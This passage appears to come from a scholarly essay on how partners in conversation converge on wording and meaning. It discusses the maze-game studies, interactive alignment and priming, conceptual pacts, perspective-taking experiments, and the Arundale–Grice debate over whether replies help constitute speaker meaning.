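| Co-ordinate | Gives a row and a column | "I'm at C 4." | 23.4% |
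| Line | Picks a line, then a place on it | "Third bottom line, third box from the right." | 22.5% |
| Figural | Picks out a shape in the maze | "See the rectangle at the bottom right", then its top left corner | 17.3% |

Partners tended to use the same scheme. Garrod and Anderson could compare two games for 20 pairs. Of these pairs, 10 shared a favourite scheme in the first game and 19 did in the second. If the players had chosen independently, fewer than a third of the pairs would have matched.

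Pairs also gave individual words their own meanings. Some used "row" for horizontal lines and others for vertical ones. Several pairs said "the second row" without specifying which end they were counting from, but said "the bottom line" instead of "the bottom row". Garrod and Anderson argue that these players had come to use "row" to mean one of a numbered series, so they needed another word for a line identified by its position at the bottom.

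Players talked about what a term meant or how to picture the maze, as in "imagine it as a grid", in only 15 games, and in nine of those they did so only after finishing a whole game. They often departed from the scheme they agreed on, which predicted only 59% of the descriptions that followed.

### Saying it the way you heard it

Garrod and Anderson explain the convergence by a simple rule they call output/input co-ordination. To understand "third row, two along", a player has to picture the maze as a stack of rows. He then describes his own position using the same picture. If both players do this, they soon describe the maze in the same way, and neither has to work out what the other is thinking.

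The rule is easiest to see when somebody breaks it. One pair had been giving positions in the form "second row from the top". Then one of them said, "Third row, at the left," and his partner asked, "You mean third row from the very top on the very left?" The first player went back to the old form and kept to it. His partner's question was a restricted offer, like Hoàn's "You excluded that amount?", but it both checked the position and restored the old form.

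Two players who followed the rule strictly could never improve on their first scheme, because trying something new would break the rule. Yet players did improve. Nine of them mainly used shapes in the first game and only two in the second, while the number who mainly used co-ordinates rose from four to eleven. Garrod and Anderson suggest that one player sometimes leads and the other follows. In one pair, A described horizontal rows and B answered with columns, which he then began to call "rows". A gave way and used "row" for columns too. When B shortened his description to "Three, three", A replied, "Five, four," and they used pairs of numbers in all 54 of their remaining descriptions.

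### Alignment without mind-reading

In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) turned the rule into a general theory called interactive alignment. Two people are aligned at some level of language when they have the same representation at that level, such as the same word for a thing or the same grammatical construction. Their situation models may also be aligned. A situation model is a person's picture of what the conversation is about, including who is involved, where, when and why. Pickering and Garrod think that conversation succeeds when the partners' situation models are roughly the same.

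They attribute this to priming. Hearing a word or a construction activates it in the listener's mind, so she is more likely to use it when she speaks. Alignment at one level then strengthens alignment at others, which they call percolation. Partners who share words come to share constructions and senses, and eventually a picture of the situation. The process is largely automatic and takes almost no effort.

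Pickering and Garrod's main evidence that grammar can be primed comes from an experiment by Holly Branigan and colleagues, in which a participant and a confederate of the experimenter took turns describing pictures. If the confederate said "the cowboy offering the robber the banana" rather than "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber", the participant tended to use the same construction for the next picture. The tendency was much stronger if the next picture called for the same verb. Pickering and Garrod take this stronger effect as a case of percolation, as they do the finding that people say "the sheep that's red" more often after hearing "the goat that's red" than after "the book that's red".

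Common ground matters much less in this theory than in Clark's. Pickering and Garrod argue that keeping a separate record of what a partner knows would be far too much work for ordinary conversation. Two people who have heard and said the same things will have the same things in mind, so each can assume that what is easy for them is easy for the other. Pickering and Garrod call this shared information implicit common ground. In their account, people reason about each other's knowledge only when they have to, for example to deceive someone or when simpler ways of fixing a misunderstanding have failed.

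One of the simpler remedies is repair. A listener checks whether an utterance makes sense given her own understanding of the situation, and if it doesn't, she rephrases it and lets the speaker respond. In Pickering and Garrod's example from a maze game, A said he was "two along from the bottom one up", starting from the left. B rephrased this as one along and one up, and A said, "Yeah." Nearly thirty turns later B said "one along, one up" again, and this time A objected that he was two along, because he was in the second box. A had been counting boxes, and B had been counting the links between them. They kept rephrasing until A said "two along, two up" and B could tell where he was.

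On this account, neither man had to think about how the other was counting. That fits most of the exchange, in which each repeats or rewords what he has heard. But just before they agreed, A said, "if you take: the first box as being one up". He was explaining his way of counting, which he would hardly have done unless he suspected that B counted differently.

### Whose name is it?

Clark argues that partners converge because one offers a description and the other accepts it. Susan Brennan and Clark (1996) call the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to see an object in a particular way. In their experiments, a speaker who had called a shoe "the loafer" to distinguish it from other shoes often went on saying "loafer" when it was the only shoe left and "the shoe" would have done. Priming could explain that, but a word that has become easy to say should be easy to say to anyone,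 and speakers were more likely to keep the old name with the partner who had accepted it than with somebody new.

*When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003) reports a test of the same idea on listeners. Participants worked with a speaker, in fact a confederate, who used the same name for an object each time. Then either that speaker or a new one referred to the object again, with either the old name or a new one. When listeners heard the old name, they found the object equally quickly whoever said it. When they heard a new name, they were slower if it came from the original speaker than if it came from a new one. They apparently wondered why someone who had always used one name for the object would now use another.

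Priming can explain the first result, since a familiar name helps regardless of who says it. Priming alone has trouble explaining the second, because the new name was equally unfamiliar from either speaker. Metzing (2004), in a commentary on the theory, objected that it ignores this kind of adjustment to particular partners. A defender might answer that a listener's memory links a voice with a word, so the mismatch slows her down even if she doesn't think about any agreement. This would explain the delay, but it implies that people keep track of who said what. Pacts also seem easier to drop than habits. In a later experiment with a conversational game, players showed little sign of keeping an agreed name once their goals or the information they needed had changed.

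### The hidden candle

If people routinely rely on common ground, a listener should not even consider an object that she knows the speaker can't see. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested this by placing a rack of sixteen slots between a participant and a research assistant posing as another participant. The assistant told the participant which objects to move. Some slots had closed backs, so only the participant could see what was in them. The two swapped places during practice to make sure the participant understood this. A camera on a headband tracked her eyes.

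In one arrangement the participant could see three candles, but the assistant could see only two because the smallest was in a slot closed off from his view. When the assistant asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see. For comparison, other participants got the same instruction with an irrelevant object, such as a toy monkey, in the closed slot.

Twenty people took part in the first experiment. They looked at the closed slot an average of 1.01 times, for 420 milliseconds in total, when it held a possible match, and 0.65 times, for 178 milliseconds, when it didn't. A hidden match delayed their final choice by about 1.4 seconds on average, or 0.7 seconds comparing medians, which a few very slow trials can't distort. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of trials and moved it in 17%. Nobody reached for the object in the slot when it was irrelevant.

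Keysar and colleagues then ran the experiment with forty more people, who put the objects in the closed slots themselves. They still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials. Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes interpret from their own viewpoint first, then use what they know of the speaker's viewpoint to correct any mistake. This saves effort, and the risk is small because in most conversations the speaker will notice an error and put it right.

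The design made this mistake unusually tempting, however, because the hidden candle was the one that best fitted the words. The assistant was also following a script. A speaker who chose his own words and knew that some slots were closed to him might well have said "the small candle on the left". Participants did take some account of the assistant's viewpoint. In the five seconds before the instruction, they looked more often at objects that both could see. Keysar and colleagues grant that their results fit two theories, one in which common ground has no influence at first and another in which it makes listeners less likely to consider a hidden object but doesn't rule it out.

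Later experiments favour the second theory. In *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) tracked people's eyes as they followed instructions from a speaker they couldn't see. Sometimes there were two identical objects, one known to both people and one known only to the listener. The private object distracted listeners, as Keysar's candle had, but they were always more likely to look at the shared one.

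Pickering and Garrod replied that this task was repetitive, used few objects and drew attention to the difference in knowledge, so listeners could work out a special strategy for it. In *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) weakened this reply considerably with an experiment that used adjectives. Suppose you can see a large and a small duck and a large and a small box, but the speaker can't see the small box. When she says "the big...", she probably means the duck, because she has no reason to call the only box she can see big. Listeners used this kind of clue from the earliest moments, before hearing the noun, although nothing unusual in the situation had prompted them to. Even children of five and six take account of what a speaker can see as soon as they start listening.

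The errors are nevertheless real, since adults kept making them when researchers ran Keysar's game again in three further experiments. Switching between viewpoints did not make the errors more frequent, but people did worse when they had to interpret instructions from the speaker's viewpoint than when they had to follow an arbitrary rule. Adults seem to know what a speaker can't see but to have trouble using that knowledge quickly. This counts equally against theories in which listeners consider only shared objects and theories in which they think about the speaker's knowledge only after something has gone wrong.

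### Ordinary talk

Pickering and Garrod's theory holds that hearing a construction makes people readier to use it. If so, people talking outside the laboratory should also repeat each other's grammar more often than chance would predict, most of all in the next turn. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, tested this on two collections of everyday British conversation, one with 6,616 turns by 92 people and the other with 95,169 turns by 2,020 people.

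For each turn, they compared its grammatical structures with those in each of the other speaker's five preceding turns, scoring the overlap from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for exact repetition. To estimate chance overlap, they kept each person's turns in order and replaced the other speaker's with turns taken at random from elsewhere in the collection. They also allowed for repeated words, because someone who repeats "give" is likely to repeat some of the grammar that goes with it, which is not evidence that speakers pick up the grammar itself from each other.

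With this allowance made, people shared less grammar with the turn they were answering than with a random turn from a stranger. The score was 0.024 below chance in the smaller collection and 0.011 below in the larger. These differences are small, but priming should have put the score above chance. The overlap also rose towards chance over the following turns, when any priming should have been fading. People did not repeat their own grammar more than chance either.

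Healey and colleagues think this is because people have to respond to what they hear. In one recording, a speaker says, "And it's Eileen's anniversary as well today," and another answers, "Oh bugger Eileen!" The second speaker repeats the name, which connects the remarks, but puts it in a different sentence to give an opinion of her. In the larger collection, only about 9% of words matched from one turn to the next, little more than chance.

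The study doesn't show that grammatical priming is an artefact of laboratory experiments. Healey and colleagues averaged over all constructions, and those that experimenters favour, such as the two ways of describing the cowboy and his banana, are rare in conversation and may behave differently. They also didn't measure whether speakers shared a way of picturing things, as Garrod and Anderson had. An earlier study they cite found that people repeated each other's grammar more than chance when they described routes face to face, but less when they chatted on the telephone. This makes sense if repetition depends on what people are doing. Maze players take turns saying where they are, so they have reason to say it in the same form, whereas someone who has just heard a piece of news has to respond to it, which is a different task from telling it.

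The harder problem for Pickering and Garrod is that they expected matching grammar to help partners reach a shared picture. If people understand each other in ordinary talk while their grammar diverges, something else must explain most of that understanding.

### Questions in the maze

Repair is the obvious candidate. Mills and Healey returned to the maze game and got results that neither priming nor the other main mechanisms in existing theories readily explained. They conclude that players use matching to reach a shared picture, and that it doesn't just happen when partners are getting on well. On that view, the player who asked "You mean third row from the very top?" was using a familiar form of words, but he was also checking whether his partner still meant the same thing by "row".

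We can't tell from recordings alone whether such questions help, because pairs who ask more of them may simply be having more trouble. Mills and Healey therefore had players type to each other through a chat program that inserted fake clarification requests, which seemed to come from the partner. They controlled when each question appeared and what kind it was, so they could see how it affected the descriptions that followed.

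Some of the older evidence also points to repair. Copying explains why partners end up with the same scheme but not why so many moved to a more abstract one. Pickering and Garrod themselves report that the more skilled players, older children and adults, tended to try a new scheme instead of copying when they had failed to understand their partner's last description, whereas seven-year-olds were drawn back to matching it.

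### Towards a combined account

Pickering and Garrod have since given more room to what partners do deliberately. In 2006 they discussed how speakers can choose not to align, as when a politician avoids an opponent's name for a policy. Their book *Understanding Dialogue* (2021) describes conversation as two people working in a shared workspace, a mental space where both put their contributions. Each watches it, predicts what will come next and comments on what is there, saying "okay" if all is well or "what?" if it isn't. In this account, people also keep track of whether they are aligned, so they no longer turn to repair only after automatic matching has failed.

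*Mechanisms of alignment* (2023) gives an example in which A says she has one class in the evening, B asks, "On Mondays?", and A says, "Wednesdays." The speakers have to align their understanding of A's schedule, but they also have to keep track of the conversation itself, such as whose turn it is. Priming has little to do with A's answer, which is useful to B because it is not the word B used.

This brings the theory close to Clark's, in which "okay" and "On Mondays?" would both belong to the acceptance phase. The two theories still differ on how much each partner has to represent. In Pickering and Garrod's version, a person needs to notice whether the two partners agree, but usually doesn't need to track the other's beliefs. The hidden candle experiment suggests that this is about right for a hurried listener, though Heller's result shows that it is incomplete. Tanenhaus (2004) had already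 argued that a model of dialogue must include what speaker and hearer are each committed to, separately as well as jointly, and that priming can't supply this.

Other researchers no longer treat convergence as the normal outcome. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) reviews a model in which partners align on some things and complement each other on others, for example when one tells a story and the other listens. In a study of people solving problems together, the partners' words and grammar became less alike over time, while their meanings became more alike. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reach a shared understanding mainly through shared wording, though the partners may have needed some common vocabulary before they could safely diverge from it.

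### Same words, different pictures

Players can also use the same words and mean different things. Garrod and Anderson point out that in a grid five boxes wide and five high, the middle box is "C 3" whichever corner a player counts from. Two players who count from opposite sides will both say "C 3", and each will take the other's words as confirmation. They will find out only when one of them moves a box to the right and calls it "D 3", which for the other is a box to the left. Pickering and Garrod give the example of two people who talk about John without realising that they know different Johns. The radio host and his caller had the same problem with "there", which meant Vietnam to one and Korea to the other.

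These cases support Traum's doubts about repetition as evidence of understanding. B's "two along" showed A only that B had heard him. A did better by saying he was in the second box, because B could check that against the maze.

The maze game provides some of the best support for the settlement claim. After a pair had called verticals "rows" for ten minutes, a player who used the word for a horizontal would have had to explain himself, whatever its dictionary meaning. Pickering and Garrod go further and write that what is being communicated depends on the partners' agreement, which sounds like the constitution claim. That claim is true of what the words meant, since only the partners' exchanges made "two along" a count of boxes rather than links. But which box A meant didn't depend on agreement. He was in the same place the whole time, and he knew which box he meant when he said "Yeah" to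 the wrong count.

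## Arundale against Grice: whether the reply helps to make the meaning

The maze player who said "Yeah" to the wrong count knew which box he was in, but a speaker who hints may have nothing so definite in mind. In *The interactional achievement of speaker meaning*, Elder and Haugh (2018) analyse a recording in which a researcher called Mike visits Mary, his old music teacher. She has offered him biscuits and they have both started eating. She says she hasn't got him a plate, "but there's one in the cupboard if you want one." Mike says it should be okay and is starting another sentence when she asks, "You alright?" He talks over her to ask whether she wants one. Mary starts to say yes, breaks off, and says "it's less messier actually." Mike says "okay" and gets plates for both of them while she tells him which shelf they are on.

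Her remark about the cupboard sounds like an offer of one plate, yet Mike ended up fetching two. Elder and Haugh list four things that Mary could have meant by it:

(a) Mike can have a plate if he wants one;

(b) she wants him to get one for himself;

(c) she wants him to get one for her;

(d) she wants him to get one for each of them.

A follower of Grice will say that Mary meant whichever of these she intended Mike to recognise when she spoke. Elder and Haugh say that she and Mike settled on (d) over several turns, and that a theory of speaker meaning should describe what the two settled on. Elder and Haugh build on the work of Robert Arundale, a communication scholar who has defended a version of the constitution claim against Grice.

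### What Mary may have had in mind

The recording is consistent with several accounts of what happened. In one, Mary was only offering Mike a plate. He understood her and declined, and then she noticed the crumbs and changed her mind. Her remark about the mess was a new request, and her earlier remark was still an offer. In another, she hinted from the start that she wanted two plates, and Mike misread her twice, first by declining and then by supposing that only she wanted a plate.

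She may also have had nothing so exact in mind. Perhaps she felt that there ought to be plates and left it to Mike to do something. Grice can allow for this. Elder, in *Negotiating What Is Said in the Face of Miscommunication*, quotes a passage in which Grice grants that what a speaker implies may be an open list of alternatives, and so indeterminate.

In each of these histories, what Mary meant was settled by the time she stopped talking about the cupboard. Mike's answers could show her how he had understood her, but they could not change what she meant. We don't know which history is true, but for Grice that is only a gap in our knowledge of Mary.

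Another of Elder and Haugh's examples shows why hints are still awkward for him. Sirl and his guest Michael reach the bathroom door at the same moment. Sirl asks what time Michael is leaving. Michael says in about an hour and asks whether Sirl is in a hurry. "No, no. Just asking," Sirl says, but he keeps standing there. After two seconds Michael asks whether Sirl would like to use the bathroom first, and Sirl says, "Yeah, sure, if you don't mind."

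For Grice, a speaker means something only if he wants the hearer to recognise what he is after. Sirl may have hoped that Michael would give way without noticing that Sirl wanted him to. If so, he didn't mean that Michael should give way, just as the man in Grice's example meant nothing by leaving the handkerchief. If he wanted Michael to notice but also wanted to be able to deny it, he did mean it, and "Just asking" was a small lie. That seems a sensible distinction, but nobody can tell from a recording which of these Sirl wanted. Elder and Haugh describe only what the recording shows, which is that he avoided having to answer for a request.

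### Provisional and operative readings

In *The emergence of social order in everyday interacting*, Arundale (2023) explains his theory, the Conjoint Co-constituting Model of Communicating, through a conversation between a student, Sissy, and her grandmother, a nurse. The grandmother has been commenting on Sissy's thinness. She asks what happens to the food Sissy eats, and adds that Sissy isn't getting any bigger. "What do you mean by that?" says Sissy. Her grandmother says that Sissy throws up her food and knows it. Sissy answers that her grandmother is "so full of shit".

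Arundale follows Sissy's question through these three turns. When Sissy asks it, she takes it as a request for an explanation, and her grandmother forms her own interpretation as she listens. Both interpretations are provisional because neither of them yet has evidence of how the other understands the question, though Sissy may have no doubt about what she is asking.

The grandmother's answer shows Sissy that her question has come across as a request to be explicit. Sissy's reading of her own question now becomes operative, meaning she can use it to carry on, because it takes account of how the grandmother evidently read the words. The grandmother's reading stays provisional for one more turn, because she hasn't yet found out whether Sissy took the question the same way. Sissy's retort treats the answer as an answer, though an outrageous one, and from this the grandmother can infer that she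 had understood the question.

So a speaker needs one reply before her reading of her own utterance becomes operative, and the hearer also needs the speaker's next turn. After the third turn both women have operative readings, and both readings depend on the same two later turns. Arundale says that they have "conjointly co-constituted" their readings. He compares the pair to a complex system, such as a living body, which has properties that its parts don't have in isolation.

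Arundale is claiming less than the phrase suggests. Each woman still has her own interpretation, which can change later in that conversation or in another. *The Conjoint Co-constituting Model of Communicating*, a chapter in Arundale's book *Communicating & Relating*, denies that the process creates "intersubjectivity", the mutual understanding that Schegloff thought repair protects. Arundale claims that people's interpretations depend on one another as they develop, which doesn't imply that the pair share a single meaning.

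The example also includes an exchange that fits Grice better. Sissy asked what her grandmother had meant by an earlier remark, and her grandmother could tell her. Arundale himself describes the answer as making explicit "what she had meant in asking" about the food. At that moment Sissy had shown only that she didn't follow, or was pretending not to, so her grandmother hadn't needed Sissy's help to know what she herself had meant.

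### Is it the same old picture?

People long explained communication as encoding and decoding, in which the speaker puts a meaning into words and the hearer extracts it. Most theorists of language use have dropped this explanation because it doesn't describe what people do, and say with Grice that the hearer recognises the speaker's intention. Arundale (2008), in *Against (Gricean) intentions at the heart of human interaction*, argues that they have kept the old framework, in which one person starts with a complete meaning and communication succeeds when the other arrives at the same one.

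Arundale was criticising Levinson, who had recently put the capacity for Gricean intentions at the centre of human interaction. According to Haugh's introduction to the debate, *Intention in pragmatics* (2008), Arundale's main complaint is that utterances in a conversation affect one another in both directions. A turn limits what can sensibly come next, and what comes next can change what people take the turn to have been. A theory of how one hearer recognises the intention behind one utterance leaves this out. Arundale would instead put how people attribute meanings to each other, and hold each other accountable for them, at the centre.

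The complaint is fair to any theory that only examines utterances one at a time, but less fair to Grice, whose hearers don't decode anything when they see a man point at the door and work out that he wants them to leave. Grice's theory does share the telegram model's assumption that the speaker's meaning exists before the hearer interprets it. But the dispute is about whether that assumption is a mistake, so the resemblance to a discredited theory is weak evidence against Grice.

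### Six turns about a plate

Elder and Haugh formalize Arundale's distinction, using notation adapted from the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff. Their account begins with three steps.

1. A says something, which makes public how she expects B to understand it.

2. B answers, which makes public how he thinks A expected him to understand it.

3. A answers him, which makes public how she thinks he understood it.

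Each public reading has a private counterpart that other people can only guess at. Elder and Haugh label every reading by person, by whether it is public (Pb) or private (Pv), and by time. Mary is MP, so MP_Pb(t3) is the reading of her first remark that she makes public at the third turn. They also place a private reading at t0, before the first remark, for what the speaker expected her words to convey. They say that analysts can't observe this reading and that they include it only for completeness.

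At the third turn, A can correct B's reading, confirm it or simply go on. She can also accept a reading she didn't intend, perhaps because it suits her, or because correcting it would be embarrassing or not worth the trouble. Ruth did this when she thanked Colin for opening the window.

In a simple case three turns are enough. Chad, standing in a hallway with his small son, asks Debbie whether she is going to be free from 1:30 to 2:30. She thinks so, and asks, "You want me to watch him?" Chad says, "Yeah." The plates took six:

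| Turn | Words | Reading of Mary's first remark |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | "there's one in the cupboard if you want one" | (a), (b), (c) and (d) all possible |
| Mike | "should be okay" | (a), an offer to him |
| Mary | "You alright?" | Not just (a) |
| Mike | "do you want one?" | (c), a request for her |
| Mary | "it's less messier actually" | (d), plates for both |
| Mike | "okay" | (d) |

Each reading in the right-hand column responds to the one above it. Elder and Haugh call the result non-summative because nobody could get it by adding what Mary intended to what Mike inferred from her first remark alone.

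Some steps are firmer than others. "It's less messier" would be a reason for anyone eating a biscuit, but Elder and Haugh take it to mean plates for two, although Mary had just begun to accept one for herself. Mike's next action is better evidence for (d) than anything she said. Their notation also joins the four opening readings with the logical sign for "and", although the surrounding discussion presents them as options. This matters because "and" would mean that Mary's words publicly made one offer and three requests at once, whereas "or" would mean that they left open which she was making, which Grice could accept.

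Elder and Haugh concede that Mary may have wanted plates for both of them all along, or may have formed the wish while watching Mike eat. Since nobody can tell, they decline to attribute any prior intention to her, and say that what she intended doesn't much matter for their purposes. They prefer to call what she did "prompting", because "hinting" implies that she knew what she wanted.

This is a reasonable policy for people who work from recordings, but it can't show that Mary had no definite meaning when she spoke. If she had told a neighbour that morning that she was going to get Mike to use a plate, the recording would be the same, but we would know that her remark was more than an offer.

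The confirmations in these examples also fall short of what the constitution claim needs. Debbie asked what Chad wanted, not what his question had meant. His "Yeah" would be true even if he had thought of leaving the boy with her only when she mentioned it. Elder and Haugh hold that his answer also confirms her reading of his question, and it does let her go on treating the question as a request. But neither Chad nor Mary says anything like "That's what I meant."

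Elder's chapter offers better evidence that speakers can leave a meaning unfinished. Two people are talking about a tennis coach who may take on too large a mortgage. One begins a sentence about what follows if he has good bank rates "and he's got a steady job", but doesn't finish it. The other says, "That's true." The first speaker could have gone on to say that the coach could pay, or that he would be all right, and may not have had one ending in mind. The reply doesn't supply an ending either. It leaves the meaning no more exact, yet the two understand each other well enough to carry on.

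Elder proposes that a hearer's response can override what the speaker intended, as long as it is compatible with the speaker's wider goal in the conversation. This condition makes the proposal more plausible and brings it closer to Grice, because the speaker has the goal before the reply. Mary's goal may have been a clean table, and plates for two were compatible with that. Ruth wanted to be warm, so by this test an open window doesn't become what she meant, even though she thanked Colin for it.

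### What speakers have to answer for

People care which reading prevails because others will hold them to it, which conversation analysts call accountability. Others may also expect a speaker to stand by what she only implies. Haugh (2012), in *On understandings of intention*, explains this by our presumption that what people say is about something and that they are responsible for saying it, rather than by what the speaker intended. We can therefore hold people to meanings that don't match what they claim to have intended. Albert became committed to an invitation in much this way, though he had apparently accepted Barbara's reading. On Haugh's account, a speaker may have to answer even for a reading that she rejects.

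Much of what speakers may have to answer for never becomes the main point of the conversation. In *Exposing and avoiding unwanted inferences in conversational interaction*, Elder and Haugh (2023) distinguish primary from secondary meanings. The primary meaning is what the hearer has to infer to give a suitable reply. Secondary meanings are anything else she could infer that would not change which replies are suitable.

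In one example, two students, Jane and Issac, have just met at an Australian university. Jane says that her classes have people of many nationalities, and Issac says that Australia has a lot of Asians. He then adds, unprompted, that he doesn't mean they are similar, and lists Chinese, Japanese, Malaysians and Koreans. The two had earlier discussed whether words like "Asian" might be racist. Jane could have answered his remark without inferring that he thought all Asians were alike, so this was a secondary meaning, which he disclaimed in case she had inferred it.

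In a telephone call between two other students, Skeet says she is tired because she went to bed too late the night before. Dee-Ann puts on an exaggerated accent and says, "Not my fault." Skeet says, "I didn't say that." Elder and Haugh notice that Skeet is careful to deny only that she said Dee-Ann was to blame, which leaves open whether she implied it, or something like it.

Both disclaimers support the claim that replies and corrections determine what people may hold a speaker to. Issac's is harder to reconcile with the constitution claim. He could tell that he didn't mean a particular reading of his words while Jane was still listening, so he can't have needed her reply to know that. Elder and Haugh accept that speakers have private beliefs about what they have said. Elder's later book, *Pragmatic Inference* (2024), covers misunderstanding, accountability and deniability.

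### Wedgwood's rebuttal

Wedgwood (2011), in *The individual in interaction*, defended intentions against Arundale and Haugh. He argued that every theory of communication needs some notion of intention, and that their own models contain an unacknowledged one. He also thought that theories of how individuals interpret utterances could already account for the back-and-forth of conversation, and that critics had made their task too easy by attacking a narrow and rigid idea of intention.

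He and Haugh applied their theories to the same exchange. Emma, an acupuncturist, has been explaining her work to Chris, whom she has just met. He asks, "Can you fix patellar tendonitis?" (a knee complaint) and laughs softly. After 1.7 seconds she says, "Maybe, yeah." A little later she asks whether he has it, and he says he does. More than a minute after that he asks for her card.

Haugh thinks that Chris could have been leading up to a request for treatment, teasing Emma about her claims for acupuncture, or both, and that speculating about which he intended is unproductive. We do know that they went on as if he had been leading up to a request. Wedgwood answered that Chris's first attempt to communicate may not have been very successful, or that he may have wanted to be vague or change the subject. Haugh objected that nothing in the recording suggested a change of subject, and that having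 three guesses and no grounds for choosing between them proved his point.

Haugh is right about the change of subject, since the question was still about what acupuncture can do. But his evidence for the teasing comes from how Chris put the question and what Chris had said before it. About a minute earlier Chris had asked, "does it work?", also with a laugh, and Emma had already treated him as a sceptic. She never responded to the question about tendonitis as a tease, so this reading never became operative, but Haugh still regards it as a possible understanding of what Chris said. If he is right, there can be more to an utterance than the parties settle.

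Wedgwood's best argument is that to call something a misinterpretation, we have to compare it with what the speaker intended. Haugh replies that this confuses two uses of "intention". Analysts use the word for a mental state they suppose lies behind an utterance. People in conversation use it to defend themselves, and they may equally appeal to what the words mean or to the circumstances. So a speaker's protest that she didn't intend something doesn't prove that a particular mental state produced her words.

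Arundale (2012) replied to Wedgwood in the same journal issue. He argued that Wedgwood's rebuttal fails because Wedgwood never examined the assumptions behind his own view of communication, which Arundale still classed as encoding and decoding. This explains why they failed to address each other's points, but it does not answer Wedgwood's charge about hidden intentions.

The charge does hold against Elder and Haugh's later model. At the third turn, A can correct B if he took her words differently from how she expected him to. Like Annie when she rejected the shelters, A needs something to compare his reading with, and the only candidate in the model is her private reading at t0. Elder and Haugh say they include this reading merely to complete the picture, but without it they couldn't distinguish a speaker who corrects a misreading from one who changes her mind.

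Wedgwood wins the argument only by stretching the notion of intention to include vague and subconscious ones. His example of a subconscious intention is a speaker whose accent drifts towards that of the person she is talking to. Haugh objects that if neither party need be aware of such an intention, no observation could show that it was absent. So every utterance may have some intention behind it, but in a sense of "intention" too weak to show what Mary meant. Haugh also says that what goes on in individual minds is necessary, though not sufficient, for explaining conversation, so he and Wedgwood are closer than their tone suggests.

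### Reports, lies and letters

People usually use the past tense to say what they meant. Haugh discusses an example from Levinson in which A asks B whether he is going to a talk by the philosopher Karl Popper that afternoon. B says he can't make it, and A says, "Ah okay," and lets the matter drop. Then B says, "You wanted me to record it didn't you", and A laughs and says, "Yeah." B's question would make no sense unless A might have wanted something before B thought of asking.

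Arundale's defenders can point out that such reports aren't always reliable. Dan, the therapist, may have been criticising Al when he assured Roger that he wasn't. But Dan could have been insincere only if there was a fact for him to misreport. On the constitution claim, saying "I'm not criticizing" and having Roger accept it would be enough to make it true, so Dan could not have been lying, however hostile he felt. The claim would therefore rule out a kind of dishonesty that everyone recognises.

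Speakers who give up raise the same difficulty. Suppose Mary did want Mike to use a plate, but when he said it should be okay, she sighed and let him drop crumbs. The operative meaning of her remark would be an offer, yet she could truthfully complain to a friend that she had tried to get him to use a plate. Elder and Haugh can describe this case because they allow her private reading to differ from the public one. However, they would have to add that "speaker meaning" in their sense is no longer what the speaker meant.

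Writing often gets no next turn. A shopkeeper leaves a note on the door that reads "Back in ten minutes," and customers wait or go away without replying, so he never learns how they took it. By Arundale's definitions every reading of the note stays provisional, although nobody is in any doubt about it. The sensible answer is that Arundale's theory covers conversation, not notes. Elder and Haugh partly address the problem. They say that two turns are very often enough in conversation, and that overhearers, who can't contribute, manage without the third step. They regard both cases as shortened versions of the full process. Yet if the customers know what the shopkeeper means without replying, it is hard to see why his meaning would be incomplete if he told them the same thing in person.

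It is also unclear when an operative meaning becomes final. Elder and Haugh guess that hints usually become definite enough within three to five turns, and leave the exact number to psychologists. Chris took over a minute to ask for the card, and the caller with the almanac got back on the air after several other calls. Arundale puts no limit on revision. Unlimited revision is compatible with the settlement claim, since people can reopen an agreement whenever they have reason to, but it is much stranger as an account of what a person meant. Mary's meaning would be incomplete when she spoke, complete after Mike's "okay", and open to change again if he brought up the biscuits a week later.

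### Facts or names

Several positions lie between Arundale and Grice. One doesn't use intentions to explain how people understand each other, but studies how people invoke and dispute intentions. Haugh describes work by Derek Edwards on British police interviews about damaged property. For the damage to be a crime, the police have to attribute a guilty state of mind to the suspect. On a scale from deliberate through reckless and negligent to accidental, their questions push his conduct towards deliberate, and he resists.

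Haugh studied the public row over a sermon at a Sydney mosque in which the preacher, Hilali, made comments about "uncovered meat". Hilali and his associates appealed to what he had intended and to how his own audience would have understood him, but media commentators rejected this. Haugh concludes that the two sides made different assumptions about society, and that the wider public can't have been working out Hilali's intentions. The case shows that others don't always accept a speaker's account of his own meaning, but not that Hilali's account was wrong.

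Some philosophers, as recently as 2025, have tried to keep intentions in the explanation of meaning by treating them as less private. Wittgenstein had objected that what goes on in a speaker's mind can't explain how hearers understand her, because they have no access to it. Marina Sbisà, and later Hansen and Terkourafi, concluded that explanations should rely more on hearers' meanings. The alternative is that people understand one another through their knowledge of what publicly goes with what. This knowledge is in their minds but isn't hidden, because others have it too. Speaker and hearer then each have some authority within narrow limits, but neither alone decides what was meant. Mary couldn't claim that she had been asking for a lift to the station, and Mike couldn't claim that she had told him to go home. That seems right, but (a) to (d) all fall within the limits.

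The simplest way to choose among them is to separate two questions that people ask. One is what Mary was trying to get across, and Grice's analysis gives the conditions under which an answer is true. The other is what she and Mike could go on to treat her as having asked for, and Elder and Haugh's account explains how they arrived at (d). Both answers can be right, even when they differ. Elder and Haugh list several senses of "speaker meaning", including what the speaker intends and what others take her to have communicated, whether or not she intended it. They say they don't mean to replace existing theories.

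So the quarrel is largely about which of these to call meaning. Levinson (2006) had suggested something similar in *Cognition at the heart of human interaction*, before Arundale attacked him. He thought that disagreements about the mind's place in theories of conversation came mostly from different methods and from a preference for sparse or rich descriptive vocabularies. He recommended separating what each person brings to a conversation from what emerges between them.

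Part of the disagreement is about facts, though. Arundale's side thinks that speakers often have no exact proposition in mind, and Haugh cites theories on which hearers reach many interpretations from general expectations about how people use language, without working out what this speaker intends. If both are common, Grice's analysis describes fewer utterances than his followers suppose. That would weaken his theory without establishing the constitution claim, since an unfinished meaning may stay unfinished, as it did with the tennis coach. Establishing the claim would require showing that a speaker had no definite meaning before the reply, and that afterwards both parties took her to have meant all along what they had settled on. Recordings can show only the second part. An experimenter could test the first by having speakers write down what they meant before they heard the reply.

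## From a photocopier to language models: repair when one party is a machine

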